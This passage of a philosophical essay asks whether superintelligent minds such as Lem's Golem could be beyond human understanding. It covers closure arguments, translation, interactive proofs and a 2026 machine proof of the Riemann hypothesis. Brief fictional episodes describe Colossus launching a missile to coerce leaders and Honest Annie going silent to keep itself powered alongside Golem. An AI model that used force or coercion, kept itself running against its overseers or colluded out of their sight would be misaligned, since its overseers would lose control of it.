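But that feeling can fade. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill, and that solid objects are mostly empty space. Boudry and colleagues describe how physics students first learn about atoms from a picture of planets going round a sun, then study where it fails and move on to a better one. The solar system itself once seemed strange, and Newton made it easier to grasp by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain top. After enough practice, physicists can often sense that a result in quantum mechanics is wrong before calculating it, while beginners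 have to trust the mathematics.

### What brains can do with help

Boudry and colleagues object that many arguments for closure consider only what a brain can do alone. Humans cannot see ultraviolet light, but film and detectors turn it into something they can see. No scientist could model the climate unaided, so scientists use equations and computers. People also extend what one another can understand. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the physicists involved understand it between them. Dennett calls this distributed comprehension, and he thinks people insist that understanding must belong to one person only because they are prejudiced in favour of the lone genius.

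Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. Because humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, the aliens conclude that humans will never understand curved space or quantum physics unless their biology changes. Humans now understand both, though their biology has changed little. This is a strong reply to Pinker's point because it shows that what a brain evolved to do is a bad guide to what it can learn.

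The history of science doesn't prove that people will overcome every barrier to understanding, because it records the barriers they got past and would be unlikely to include an idea that nobody could think of. Boudry and colleagues answer that the burden of proof lies with the pessimists, who would have to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, could help. They add that McGinn's position is less modest than it looks, because to know that people will never understand consciousness, he would have to know a good deal about consciousness, the human mind, and why the mind can't understand consciousness.

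Golem might know both the answer and why people will never reach it, since a superior mind could in principle see both. But the people it told would still have to take its word for the answer.

Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to human understanding to be more like a swamp than a wall. Each advance would take more effort than the last, but no particular step would be impossible. They concede that one day only a few people, and eventually none, may be able to understand some theories. Progress could therefore still stop, but people would be unsure whether they had reached the limit.

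### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and thought the change would be as great as the one that separates humans from the lower animals. He wrote that science-fiction writers had already found that their most careful forecasts ended in "the unknowable".

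Vinge's image of a wall covers two claims, that people could not foresee what would happen after the Singularity and that they could not understand it. The first is easier to defend. A chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could do so reliably would play as well as the grandmaster. But the beginner can often follow the moves when someone explains them afterwards. Similarly, events after the Singularity might surprise everyone and still make sense later.

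Vinge relies on comparisons with animals for the second claim. He acknowledges this when he asks what would happen a month or two after the Singularity and answers, "I have only analogies to point to".

### Yampolskiy's proofs and analogies

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also offers proofs. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defends two connected claims about advanced AI. The first is that some of its decisions will be unexplainable, meaning that no explanation of them can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second is that some will be incomprehensible, meaning that no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation of them.

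The first proof concerns compression. Yampolskiy argues that a useful explanation of a decision must be shorter than a full printout of the system that made it, but must keep everything relevant. Counting shows that this is not always possible. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty string, so any method that shortens all eight must give at least two of them the same shorter string. The same is true for strings of any length.

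The mathematics is sound, but it limits the machine as much as the listener. If a description cannot be shortened, even a superior mind cannot shorten it, and a person with enough time could read it in full. The result implies that some explanations must be long, but it gives no example of something a machine can grasp and a human cannot.

The answer also depends on whether an explanation must be completely accurate. Yampolskiy gives the example of a system that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. If it explains a refusal by citing the two most important, it leaves out the other 98, which also affected the result. The applicant may still learn something true and useful, such as that a higher income would have changed the decision.

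Yampolskiy's next proof uses Gödel's theorem. He matches an AI's decisions to mathematical statements and its explanations to proofs. Since some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But then the machine has no proof to share. If it moves to a stronger system in which a proof exists, people can adopt the same axioms. Yampolskiy also notes that the matching does not necessarily preserve the decisions' meaning.

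A third result, from the theory of automata (idealized computing machines), does establish a difference in kind. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check whether the brackets in an expression of any length are properly matched, because deep enough nesting requires counting higher than its states allow. A machine that can also keep a stack of notes does this easily, and no amount of training would enable the first machine to do it. A Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape to read from and write on, is more powerful still.

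Yampolskiy accepts that, given infinite time, people and superintelligent machines belong to the same computational class, and says only that they differ in practice. His case that some knowledge is beyond human understanding would hold if people were finite automata and the machines were Turing machines. Strictly speaking, though, every real brain and computer has finite memory, so the machine would also be a finite automaton, but an enormously larger one.

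He also quotes a related argument from his earlier work, that a mind with fewer possible states cannot hold a complete copy of a mind with more. This is true, but people can understand something, such as a thunderstorm, without holding a complete copy of it in their heads.

The rest of the case relies on analogies. Adults tell small children that a stork brings babies, and Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to face a wider gap when it talks to adults. But children who hear about the stork later learn the truth, so the example illustrates simplification better than closure. He also predicts a barrier at an IQ of about 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. IQ scores rank people against one another, and on the usual scale 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. No population is large enough to make that score meaningful, and the same problem applies to Golem's talk of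 brains with an IQ of 400.

His comparison of human and machine memory is more serious. People can keep about seven items in mind at once, while a machine might keep a trillion. People can write the rest down, but whether that is as good as having it all in mind is one of the main disputes between believers in closure and believers in universality.

### The universality thesis

The theory of computation can also support the opposite conclusion. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he has trouble with the idea that future AIs will be no more comprehensible to people than people are to dogs. He reasons that past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in how long they take, so no machine is as far above the Turing machine as the Turing machine is above the finite automaton.

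The novelist Greg Egan suspects that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being capable of abstract reasoning. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he compares this to his 1988 Amiga, which could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He thinks billion-year-old aliens would know a great deal that people do not, but that people could understand it with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

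Egan's fiction appears to follow the same rule. In *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, an online debate about his views, one reader discussing the novel *Diaspora* says that minds in Egan's books can be below the human level or differ from it in countless other ways, but are never meaningfully above it.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the fullest case that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. His argument about hardware, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, is that a brain can run any program a computer can, within the limits of its speed and memory, and that technology can extend both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

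Deutsch also answers the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks aliens might have hardware adapted to concepts that humans cannot grasp, just as apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch says such hardware would have to work by processing signals, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and pass them to a human brain.

Someone can run a program without understanding what it does. A participant in the debate about Egan has little doubt that one could train a chimpanzee, given infinite time and paper, to carry out the steps of a simulated human brain. The simulated brain might understand calculus, but the chimpanzee would only be making marks on paper. A reader commenting on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* similarly says that in kindergarten he could have learned to carry out every basic operation of logic, but he would not have known why he was doing it, and could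 not have worked out a step again if he forgot it.

If the chimpanzee's marks count as understanding, the universality thesis is true but almost trivial. If they do not, universal hardware is not enough for understanding, and the thesis requires a separate argument about the mind's software.

Deutsch thinks apes mainly lack the right program. He says one could in principle give an ape a human intellect by changing individual neurons in its brain, though he considers the project highly immoral. Patel presses him on differences between humans, pointing out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey. Deutsch replies that most of them could learn quantum computing, but might first have to acquire much of the culture that goes with it.

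But if people differ from apes because of a program, Golem might differ from people because it has a better one. To rule this out, Deutsch has to hold that the human program is already general enough to build any other program it needs. His evidence is the difference between creating explanations and behaving cleverly. A cat can work out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, which he attributes to sophisticated inborn routines, but no cat can tell a story about it. This is a good reason to think humans crossed an important threshold, but it isn't a good reason to think there are no more thresholds beyond it.

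One participant in the debate about Egan finds it suspicious that the only level of general intelligence would be the one humans had reached when they began farming. The coincidence would be less odd if the threshold were low, as it is for computers, where even Egan's Amiga had crossed it. The first species to cross such a threshold would naturally be only just past it, but other minds could still surpass that species only in speed and memory. However, nobody has shown that understanding works this way.

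Deutsch admits that no experiment could refute his philosophical claim that every interesting problem is soluble. He defends it by arguing that "this is beyond us" is a bad explanation, because one can say it about anything. To show that something is impossible, one needs to explain why, as the proofs that some mathematical questions are undecidable do. Even undecidability need not prevent understanding. If a law of physics contained a function nobody could calculate, physicists could still name it and study its properties.

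He is right to ask for reasons, but the universality thesis has a similar weakness. Whenever people fail to understand something, its defenders can say that those people needed more time and more space for notes.

### One hour of Golem's thought

Golem can put thoughts into words up to 400,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, a person would need about 46 years without sleep to match one hour of Golem's work, or 200 years working 2,000 hours a year.

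Speed alone is a difference of degree. Aaronson considers a human who thinks ten thousand times faster than normal, and concludes that ordinary people could follow the resulting history by playing it "in extreme slow motion". Vinge agrees that speed is the lesser advantage. He calls a mind that is only faster "weakly superhuman" and contrasts it with a strongly superhuman mind, which would be better in some deeper way. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asks. If not, the dog lacks something other than time. By the same reasoning, if Golem were only fast, a slowed-down Golem would be no cleverer than a person.

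Listeners need not spend 46 years on each hour, either. Most of the work in a discovery usually goes into finding it, and colleagues can read in a week what took its author years. But some explanations may have no short version, a possibility that Yampolskiy's counting argument allows. A person who read one line a minute, sixteen hours a day, would get through about 21 million lines in sixty years, so an argument a billion lines long would take nearly fifty lifetimes to read.

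People could divide up an explanation too long for any one of them to follow, but no one would then have followed all of it. Dennett would presumably say that the group understood it. Anyone who thinks that understanding requires one mind to see how the parts fit together will call the explanation incommunicable to any individual, even though the only difficulty is its length. A large enough difference in degree can therefore have much the same effect as a difference in kind.

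Limited working memory may be a greater difficulty than time. Harald Striepe, a commenter on Egan's interview, objects that grasping a complex relationship means modelling many things at once, so a mind with too little working memory can't make up for it by taking longer. A notebook can store a million facts, but its owner still reads them a few at a time. People partly get round this limit by grouping things, as when a fluent reader takes in a word as a single item or a mathematician treats a page of algebra as one familiar step. Nobody knows whether grouping can compress every idea enough to fit into a human mind. That uncertainty supports Golem's claim to be a different kind of mind better than any speed would.

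Egan also makes an exception for responding to events in real time, which his old Amiga could not do. A person who needed 46 years to understand each remark could not do it either. Much of what Golem knows might be something people could learn over centuries but still be useless to them in conversation.

### Hard to learn or impossible to learn

Failure to learn something never proves that it is unlearnable, because the learner may have needed more time, a better teacher or an idea nobody had thought of yet. The way people fail is more informative. One participant in the debate about Egan suggests comparing learning curves, which plot a learner's performance against effort. A chimpanzee's curve for calculus would be flat from the start, while a physics student's curve for quantum mechanics rises slowly, which is a sign that the subject is hard. If all human learners' curves levelled off at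 the same point, whatever teaching methods and aids they used, that would be evidence of a real barrier.

The test has to measure understanding as well as obedience, or the chimpanzee with infinite paper would pass. Learners could apply the idea to a new case, find a deliberate mistake, or reconstruct a step they have forgotten. Testers should also remove suspected obstacles one at a time. If better notes or a longer course help, the obstacle was memory or time. If nothing helps, closure becomes more likely, though never certain.

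Being certain that some knowledge is beyond human understanding would take a proof like the one about brackets, which identifies something the finite automaton lacks and shows that the task requires it. No one has such a proof about humans with notebooks, computers and colleagues.

Golem's image of the traveller on a globe implies that people could never on their own find the limits of their thinking. But surveyors can discover that they live on a globe without leaving it, because the angles of a large triangle drawn on its surface add up to more than 180 degrees. Logicians have similarly proved from the inside that there are things no formal system or computer can do. So Golem could perhaps have proved to its audience that human thought has a limit without first taking them beyond it.

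## Whether a machine's language could be untranslatable

Golem's third premise is that a higher mind has to speak in terms of the lower mind's picture of the world, and that translation into those terms destroys what matters. This is separate from the claim about the limits of human understanding, since someone who will never learn Hungarian can still get a great deal out of a Hungarian novel in translation. Golem claims that people could not get much from even the best translation of its thoughts.

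### Colossus and Samantha

In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which James Bridges adapted from D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, an American defence computer starts talking to its Soviet counterpart, Guardian. Polster and Ross transcribe the scene in *Colossus*, a piece for their collection on mathematics in films. The American computer begins with the multiplication table and reaches calculus in less than an hour. Soon its designer, Charles Forbin, looks at a printout and says it is way beyond him. When a colleague says it must be beyond any human being, Forbin disagrees, because they can go back and analyse the whole printout in detail. Within a few hours, his team finds a new statement about gravitation in it.

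At this stage the exchange is hard to follow, but people can translate it. Colossus is teaching Guardian from the beginning, and anyone who keeps the printout can work through the same lessons more slowly. In Jones's novel, too, the machines exchange new science faster than the scientists on either side can follow.

The film's machines then develop a language that only they can understand, which *Colossus*, an essay on a University of Southern California site, calls an "intersystem language." People get little chance to study it before the American president and the Soviet premier cut the link, and Colossus then launches a missile to make them restore it. The film therefore shows that people have not translated the language, but not that they never could.

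Colossus can also speak to people perfectly well. *Colossus and the Singularity* (Fehlinger, 2001) transcribes a later scene in which Forbin has to undress in front of the computer's cameras. He says he is as naked as the day he was born, and Colossus replies, "You were not born with a watch."

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) has a gentler version of the same situation. Theodore, who writes other people's letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. Samantha introduces him to a new system modelled on the dead philosopher Alan Watts, and explains that she and the new system are having feelings that nobody has had before and that no words describe. The new system then asks whether Theodore would mind if they continued "post-verbally", and he hears nothing more of the conversation.

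Later all the operating systems leave. When Theodore asks Samantha where it is going, it says that this would be hard to explain, but it tells him that the others are going too and that the place is not part of the physical world. It says that being with him has become like very slowly reading a book it loves, with almost endless spaces between the words. Theodore learns little about the destination from this, but he learns why Samantha is going and that he has done nothing wrong.

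Barker (2022), in *"Disembedded Buddhism" in a Techno-Global Cosmology*, finds Buddhist ideas throughout the film and describes Samantha as a consciousness that has moved beyond ego-based thought. If so, her difficulty in explaining herself may have little to do with being a machine. Human contemplatives also complain that they can't put their experiences into words, even though their listeners have the same kind of brain.

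"Post-verbal" communication need not use language. One computer can copy part of its memory directly into another, much as people send photographs between phones. A photograph contains no sentences to translate, though a person who saw it could describe it.

### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make sense of a completely untranslatable language. His target was the idea that people from different cultures or periods have different conceptual schemes, meaning systems of concepts so unlike each other that a thought in one may have no counterpart in another. He assumed that two people have different schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages. The core of his argument runs like this:

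1. To treat a stream of signals as speech, listeners must credit the speaker with many detailed beliefs and intentions.
2. They cannot credit a speaker with beliefs that detailed unless they can translate what the speaker says.
3. To begin translating, they must assume that the speaker is right about most things, as they themselves see them.
4. So if listeners have good reason to call something a language, they can translate a good part of it.

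For the third and least obvious step, Davidson imagines two people watching a ketch sail past when one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) The speaker may have mistaken the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" in an unusual way. His companion can work this out only by assuming that they both see much the same thing. Davidson calls this assumption charity, and thinks translators have to make it because they could never otherwise tell a false belief from an unfamiliar word.

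Davidson argues against defining an alien language as a set of sentences that are largely true but that nobody can translate. He uses a rule from the logician Alfred Tarski, which requires a theory of truth for German, written in English, to imply, for instance, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Here, "snow is white" translates "Schnee ist weiss". Davidson thinks that without the translation, we no longer know what we mean by calling the foreign sentence true.

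Nobody doubts that Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, is writing, although it is still largely undeciphered. Scholars can read its numerals, however, and many of the tablets are plainly accounts. This supports Davidson, because the part they understand is their reason for thinking that the rest means something.

Davidson's argument is less convincing as a proof that no untranslatable language could exist. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a world where everyone permanently has the mental age of a nine-year-old. One of them suspects that there are things nobody like them could ever understand. He is right, since none of them will ever grasp general relativity, but by Davidson's reasoning his suspicion would make no sense.

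Nagel's example shows that a language could exist without our being able to recognize it. But the nine-year-olds in his example would have no good reason to say that a particular noise was a lecture on relativity. Davidson's argument therefore still limits what listeners can justifiably claim about a particular machine.

### Partial failure and go-betweens

Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places. One language may have a simple word for something that no single word in another language expresses, and people can see such gaps clearly because they can translate most of what surrounds them. He points out that writers who claim two ways of thinking are incommensurable, or impossible to translate into each other, usually describe both in one language. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, for example, used the vocabulary that scientists adopted after a revolution to explain what science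 was like before it.

That example also suggests a gap in the argument. The later scientist can describe the earlier one's ideas, but the earlier one could not have described the later one's. Davidson says he will neglect possible asymmetries of this kind, but Golem's premise is about one.

Davidson argues that when translation fails only in part, no evidence can settle whether a speaker has different concepts or different beliefs. For example, when Golem tells its audience that the universe is a fire that gravity both lights and puts out, it may be using familiar words for a concept they lack, or making a false claim that they understand.

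*In defence of a Dogma* (2004), a reply to Davidson in the journal *Ratio*, argues that alternative conceptual schemes could exist even if no language is untranslatable. Number systems suggest how this might work. Arabic and Roman numerals can both express every whole number from 1 to 3,999, so translation within that range loses nothing, but long multiplication is much easier in Arabic numerals. Similarly, a machine and its listeners might both be able to state a fact that the machine finds obvious but the listeners could confirm only through many slow steps.

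Davidson also imagines that people can translate Saturnian into English, and a Saturnian can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian might then seem to be a language wholly alien to us. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. If he told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him correctly.

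Golem is in the Saturnian's position when it reports on Honest Annie, the more powerful machine that stopped answering people. Golem speaks its listeners' language fluently, so they have less reason to wonder whether they understand it, but they still need a reason to believe that it is translating. A traveller who distrusts an interpreter can ask him to tell the other person to raise her left hand. If she does, the interpreter has passed something on, but the traveller has also learned what a few of her words mean. Good evidence that an interpreter is translating therefore tends to make the language a little less untranslatable.

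People can also learn a language without translating it. Children learn their first language this way, since they have no earlier one to translate it into. Kuhn later used this point to answer Davidson, arguing that a historian can learn to use the vocabulary of an abandoned theory even if modern terms do not match it. Guardian seems to have learned from Colossus in much the same way.

### Wittgenstein's lion

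In *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He did not explain the remark, and readers have interpreted it in several ways.

Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Many take this to mean that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, and that a lion's life is too different from ours for us to understand its words. The obvious objection is that lions, like us, drink, hunt, sleep and look after their young. If a lion made the same sound whenever it came to a waterhole, we could soon make a good guess at what the sound meant.

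The remark may apply better to a machine that never eats or sleeps than to a lion. But unlike a lion, Golem learned human facts and values from its makers.

The surrounding text supports a different reading. Just before the remark, Wittgenstein describes visitors to a strange country who have mastered its language but still do not understand its people. On this reading, we could translate the lion's words but would not understand why it said them or what it cared about.

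This fits the reason Golem gave for not breaking off the last lecture, which was "the style which has linked us". Everyone in the audience knows what each of those words means, but none of them could say confidently why that style mattered to Golem.

Daniel Dennett disagreed with Wittgenstein's claim that we could not understand a talking lion. He thought we would understand it perfectly well, but that its mind would be so different from other lions' minds that talking to it would teach us little about them. Similarly, studying a machine that chooses to lecture to people for six years may teach us little about one that stops speaking to them after nine months.

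### Facts that depend on a point of view

Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) gives another reason why translation might fail. Bats find their way by listening to echoes. A scientist could know everything about how a bat's ears and brain work without knowing what it is like for the bat to perceive a moth by echo.

Nagel distinguishes facts about what an experience is like, which only creatures with a similar enough point of view can grasp, from facts that very different creatures can understand. A Martian who could not see might learn that lightning is an electrical discharge but would not know what it looks like to us. Nagel concludes that there are facts that no human language can express.

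If Golem has experiences, what they are like may be one of those facts. But the same gap would exist in the other direction. Golem imitates emotions it does not have, so a grieving person may know something that Golem does not. Nagel's distinction therefore does not support the idea that a higher mind can hold everything in a lower one but not the reverse.

Nagel's argument about subjective experience also does not apply to most of what people would want to ask a superintelligence. How to cure a disease, whether a theorem is true and how Annie releases nuclear energy do not depend on what it is like to be anyone. Nagel does suggest that humans may be unable to form the concepts that some facts require, but that claim, about cognitive closure, needs separate support.

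### Shanahan's void of inscrutability

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, rejects Nagel's conclusion in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). He follows Wittgenstein in arguing that words such as "conscious" have meaning only through their connection with what is public, by which he means how something behaves and how it works inside.

Shanahan writes, for example, that "nobody had to enter the mind of an octopus" to conclude that it is sentient. In 2022 the UK Parliament passed a law recognizing octopuses as sentient, after a review of the scientific evidence found with high confidence that they met seven of eight criteria. Divers who had spent years watching them had come to a similar view.

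For stranger cases, he proposes that people try to "engineer an encounter". He imagines someone finding a blank white cube on the Moon. It does nothing, but scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it are a computation. After long study they realize it is simulating a world with an agent in it, and they build a way for people to enter that world and interact with the agent. They still have to decide whether the agent is conscious, but they can now use those interactions as evidence.

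Shanahan thinks that if a complex object's behaviour stayed completely unintelligible, whatever scientists tried, the language of consciousness would not apply to it. It would therefore be a mistake to say that the object might still be conscious in a way that we shall never know about. If we drew a graph of possible minds, with likeness to humans on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other, the region for minds that are very unlike us and also conscious would be empty. He calls this region the "void of inscrutability".

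Shanahan is writing about consciousness, but a similar argument applies to intelligence. People can call a chess program strong even if they cannot explain any of its moves, because they know what winning is and can see that it wins. If they could not identify any goal a machine was pursuing or any problem it had solved, they would have no reason to call it intelligent.

Shanahan's own example creates a difficulty, however, because anyone who guessed that the cube contained an agent before the scientists decoded it would have been right. He allows for this by requiring only that an encounter be possible in principle. But people who have failed to understand something usually cannot tell whether they will always fail. They might reasonably stop talking about a hidden mind for lack of evidence and still have to change their view later.

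### What people know about Honest Annie

Annie is a good test of these arguments because it says nothing to people after it cuts itself off. People have three reasons to think it is intelligent.

The first is Annie's design. Its makers built it to surpass the Golems. Shanahan would count this as public evidence, which for him includes an entity's mechanism as well as its behaviour. But a design shows only what the makers hoped for, and Annie might have broken down.

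The second is Golem's testimony that Annie is one zone of silence higher. Davidson's question about the Saturnian applies here. Golem learns almost nothing from Annie's statements, which we would expect either if Annie were far above it or if Annie's signals meant nothing and Golem were reading its own ideas into them.

The third is what Annie does. According to Golem, Annie supplies its own power by releasing nuclear energy. Stars also release nuclear energy, so that alone would not be a sign of intelligence. Annie finding a way to do it in order to keep running would be much better evidence, because people understand that purpose. The surge in both machines' electricity use on the night Golem fell silent also suggests they were acting together.

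Annie is not in Shanahan's void, because people know something about how it works and can make sense of a little of what it does. This gives them some reason to think Annie is intelligent, but apart from Golem's word, they have very little reason to think it is more intelligent than Golem. They have even less reason to think it is using a language they could not translate, because it is silent and they have nothing to try to translate.

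### What translation loses

Golem's premise could mean that translation loses precision, importance or everything.

Translation often loses precision. A weather forecaster may run a model with millions of numbers and tell the public to take an umbrella. The advice leaves out nearly all the detail, but it is true and useful, and anyone who wants more can ask for the hourly chance of rain. A longer explanation can usually recover some of the precision, until it becomes too long for anyone to follow.

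A different problem arises when a translation loses the importance of what was said, and more words may not help. Someone who explains a joke can convey every fact in it without making it funny. Similarly, Wittgenstein's visitors to the strange country understand the sentences they hear but not why they matter to the people who say them. This is the most plausible version of Golem's premise, and it fits Golem's statement that what a stronger mind cannot convey is what matters most to the speaker.

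A completely untranslatable language is possible, as Nagel's nine-year-olds suggest, but people could never have good reason to say they had found one. Untranslatability also can't fully explain why a machine that speaks their language goes silent. Such a machine may be unable to convey why its work matters to it but still be able to tell them whether a bridge will hold.

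## Using answers that nobody understands

People get a great deal of use out of things they do not understand, contrary to Golem's fourth premise, that knowledge is worthless to learners who cannot connect it to what they already know. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked it out in 1971.

Ted Chiang's very short story *The Evolution of Human Science*, published in *Nature* in 2000, takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal, twenty-five years after anyone last submitted original research to it. Metahumans, made more intelligent by gene therapy before birth, now make all the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain. For a while they also published in human languages, but the translations puzzled even the most brilliant human readers. Human scientists now try to interpret the metahumans'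 work by studying their papers, taking apart their devices and observing their laboratories from a distance.

Chiang's editor accepts that metahuman science has brought great benefits to the humans who use it, but they have lost most of their hope of adding to it. The editor still thinks the interpreters should continue, because they might find a way to raise an adult's intelligence step by step. Metahumans don't need such a treatment and might never think of looking for one.

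Lem was more relaxed than Golem about relying on a greater intelligence. His non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae* (1964) discusses an "intelligence amplifier", a machine that would do for thinking what an engine does for muscles. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) quotes Lem's suggestion that people could treat it as a "black box" and care only about the final outcome. Lem pointed out that no living person understands how all of civilization's devices work, and that people use their own brains without knowing how those work either. The comparison with devices is slightly weak, since some engineer usually understands any given device, but there might be nobody who understands the amplifier.

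In *Summa*, Lem also imagines a giant gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers, enough for every possible question. It understands nothing, so it can't follow a conversation or notice that two questions are the same. People who only collected a superintelligence's answers would be in much the same position. They would have a reply to every question they had asked but wouldn't know how to approach the next one.

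People would also need some way to tell good answers from bad ones. An engineer can test a machine-designed bridge by driving lorries over it, but many claims have no such test. Computer scientists have found a way to check some of these claims by questioning the machine.

### Cross-examining a stronger mind

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. A prover with unlimited computing power, who may be lying, tries to convince a checker of a claim. The checker has very little computing power but can toss coins. If the claim is true, an honest prover must be able to convince the checker. If it is false, no prover may succeed except with a small probability.

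One such method, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1990, checks a sum that is too long for the checker to add up. In a small example, the formula is 3xy + 2x + y + 1, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four possible results are 1, 2, 3 and 7, which total 13. Suppose that a machine falsely claims the total is 14.

1. The checker asks for a formula that gives the subtotal for each value of x. The true one is 7x + 3, which gives 3 when x is 0 and 10 when x is 1.
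2. The machine cannot send that formula, because 3 and 10 add up to 13. It sends 6x + 4 instead, which gives 4 and 10, and these add up to 14 as it claimed.
3. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 20, and puts it in place of x. The machine's formula gives 124.
4. The checker then puts 20 into the *original* formula and adds the results for y = 0 and y = 1. They are 41 and 102, which make 143, so the machine has lied.

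The trick works because the two subtotal formulas describe different straight lines, which can meet at one point at most, here x = 1. The machine has to commit before it knows which number the checker will pick, so 100 of the 101 possible choices expose it.

With two variables, it would be quicker to add up the four numbers. With thirty variables there are more than a billion numbers to add, but the checker needs only thirty rounds, one per variable, and then one calculation with the original formula. If each random number comes from a range of a million, the chance that a false total passes the check is at most thirty in a million.

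Adi Shamir showed soon afterwards that a similar method works for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time. One such problem is determining which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A machine could therefore convince people that Red can force a win without their learning why Red's strategy works.

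Golem told its audience that its proofs would not fit into human language, so they had to take its word. They might not have needed the proofs if Golem's claims had been precise enough to turn into a sum of this kind, because they could then have caught a lie with a few dozen questions. But "Minds come in levels" is not precise enough for that, and neither is most of what Golem says about itself.

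### Proving it and saying no more

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also found that a proof can convince the checker that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. They called this a zero-knowledge proof. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson published the best-known example in 1986.

A machine claims that it can colour the points of a network red, green and blue so that no two linked points have the same colour. For a large network, finding such a colouring may be far beyond the checker's ability. The machine shuffles the colours at random, so that all the red points might become blue, all the blue ones green, and so on. It seals the colour of each point in its own envelope. The checker chooses one link and opens the two envelopes at its ends, which must contain different colours. Then the machine throws the envelopes away, reshuffles the colours, and the two start again.

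If the machine has no valid colouring, at least one link must have the same colour at both ends. In a network with 100 links, the checker has at least a one in a hundred chance of finding such a link in each round. After a thousand rounds, a lying machine has about one chance in 23,000 of going undetected.

The checker sees only two different colours, chosen at random, which anyone could produce. A proof is zero-knowledge if, as here, the checker could have made up an equally plausible record of the conversation without the prover's help. So even a completely convinced checker cannot convince anyone else by showing them the record, since it might be fake.

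A computer would use encryption instead of envelopes. Goldreich and his colleagues showed that, as long as secure encryption is possible, the method works for any claim with a proof that the checker could have checked directly. This includes claims with formal proofs, in which a computer can check every step. A machine with a formal proof of a famous conjecture could therefore convince everyone that it has one without revealing a line of it.

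This is pure withholding, since the machine could reveal the colouring at any time by opening all the envelopes. The checker can also be confident that the machine *has* a colouring and doesn't just know that one exists. If someone could repeatedly rewind the machine to the moment after it sealed the envelopes and ask about a different link each time, they would soon have the entire colouring, so the machine must already have had it. A silent machine such as Honest Annie gives people no comparable evidence that it knows anything.

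### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians have recently faced the opposite case, a machine's proof that they have in full but cannot follow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero only at certain obvious points and along one line. This means, in effect, that the primes never stray far from their expected frequency.

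The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking all 175,187 files on the University of Waterloo's computers. He confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted everything, as did a second kernel written independently by other programmers. The checks finished on 21 November, one day after the release.

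Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that no computer can confirm that the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about, so a person still has to read the twenty-odd lines that state it, where small details matter. The release also covers a generalized hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of zeta. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in either of two of its statements would make that statement false, because it would then include zeros that lie off the line.

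Reading twenty lines is far quicker than reading all 17 million, which would take about 23,600 hours at five seconds a line, or nearly twelve years of full-time work. Alpöge did not publish a paper to go with these lines. He said at first that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspected that most of it was unnecessary.

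He was right. On 25 November a version of only 76,000 lines appeared, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. At the same speed, it would take about 106 hours to read, or less than three weeks. But five seconds a line is an optimistic pace for Lean, because a single line can rely on a theorem with a long proof of its own. A reader who kept up that pace would see the whole proof but probably not understand it.

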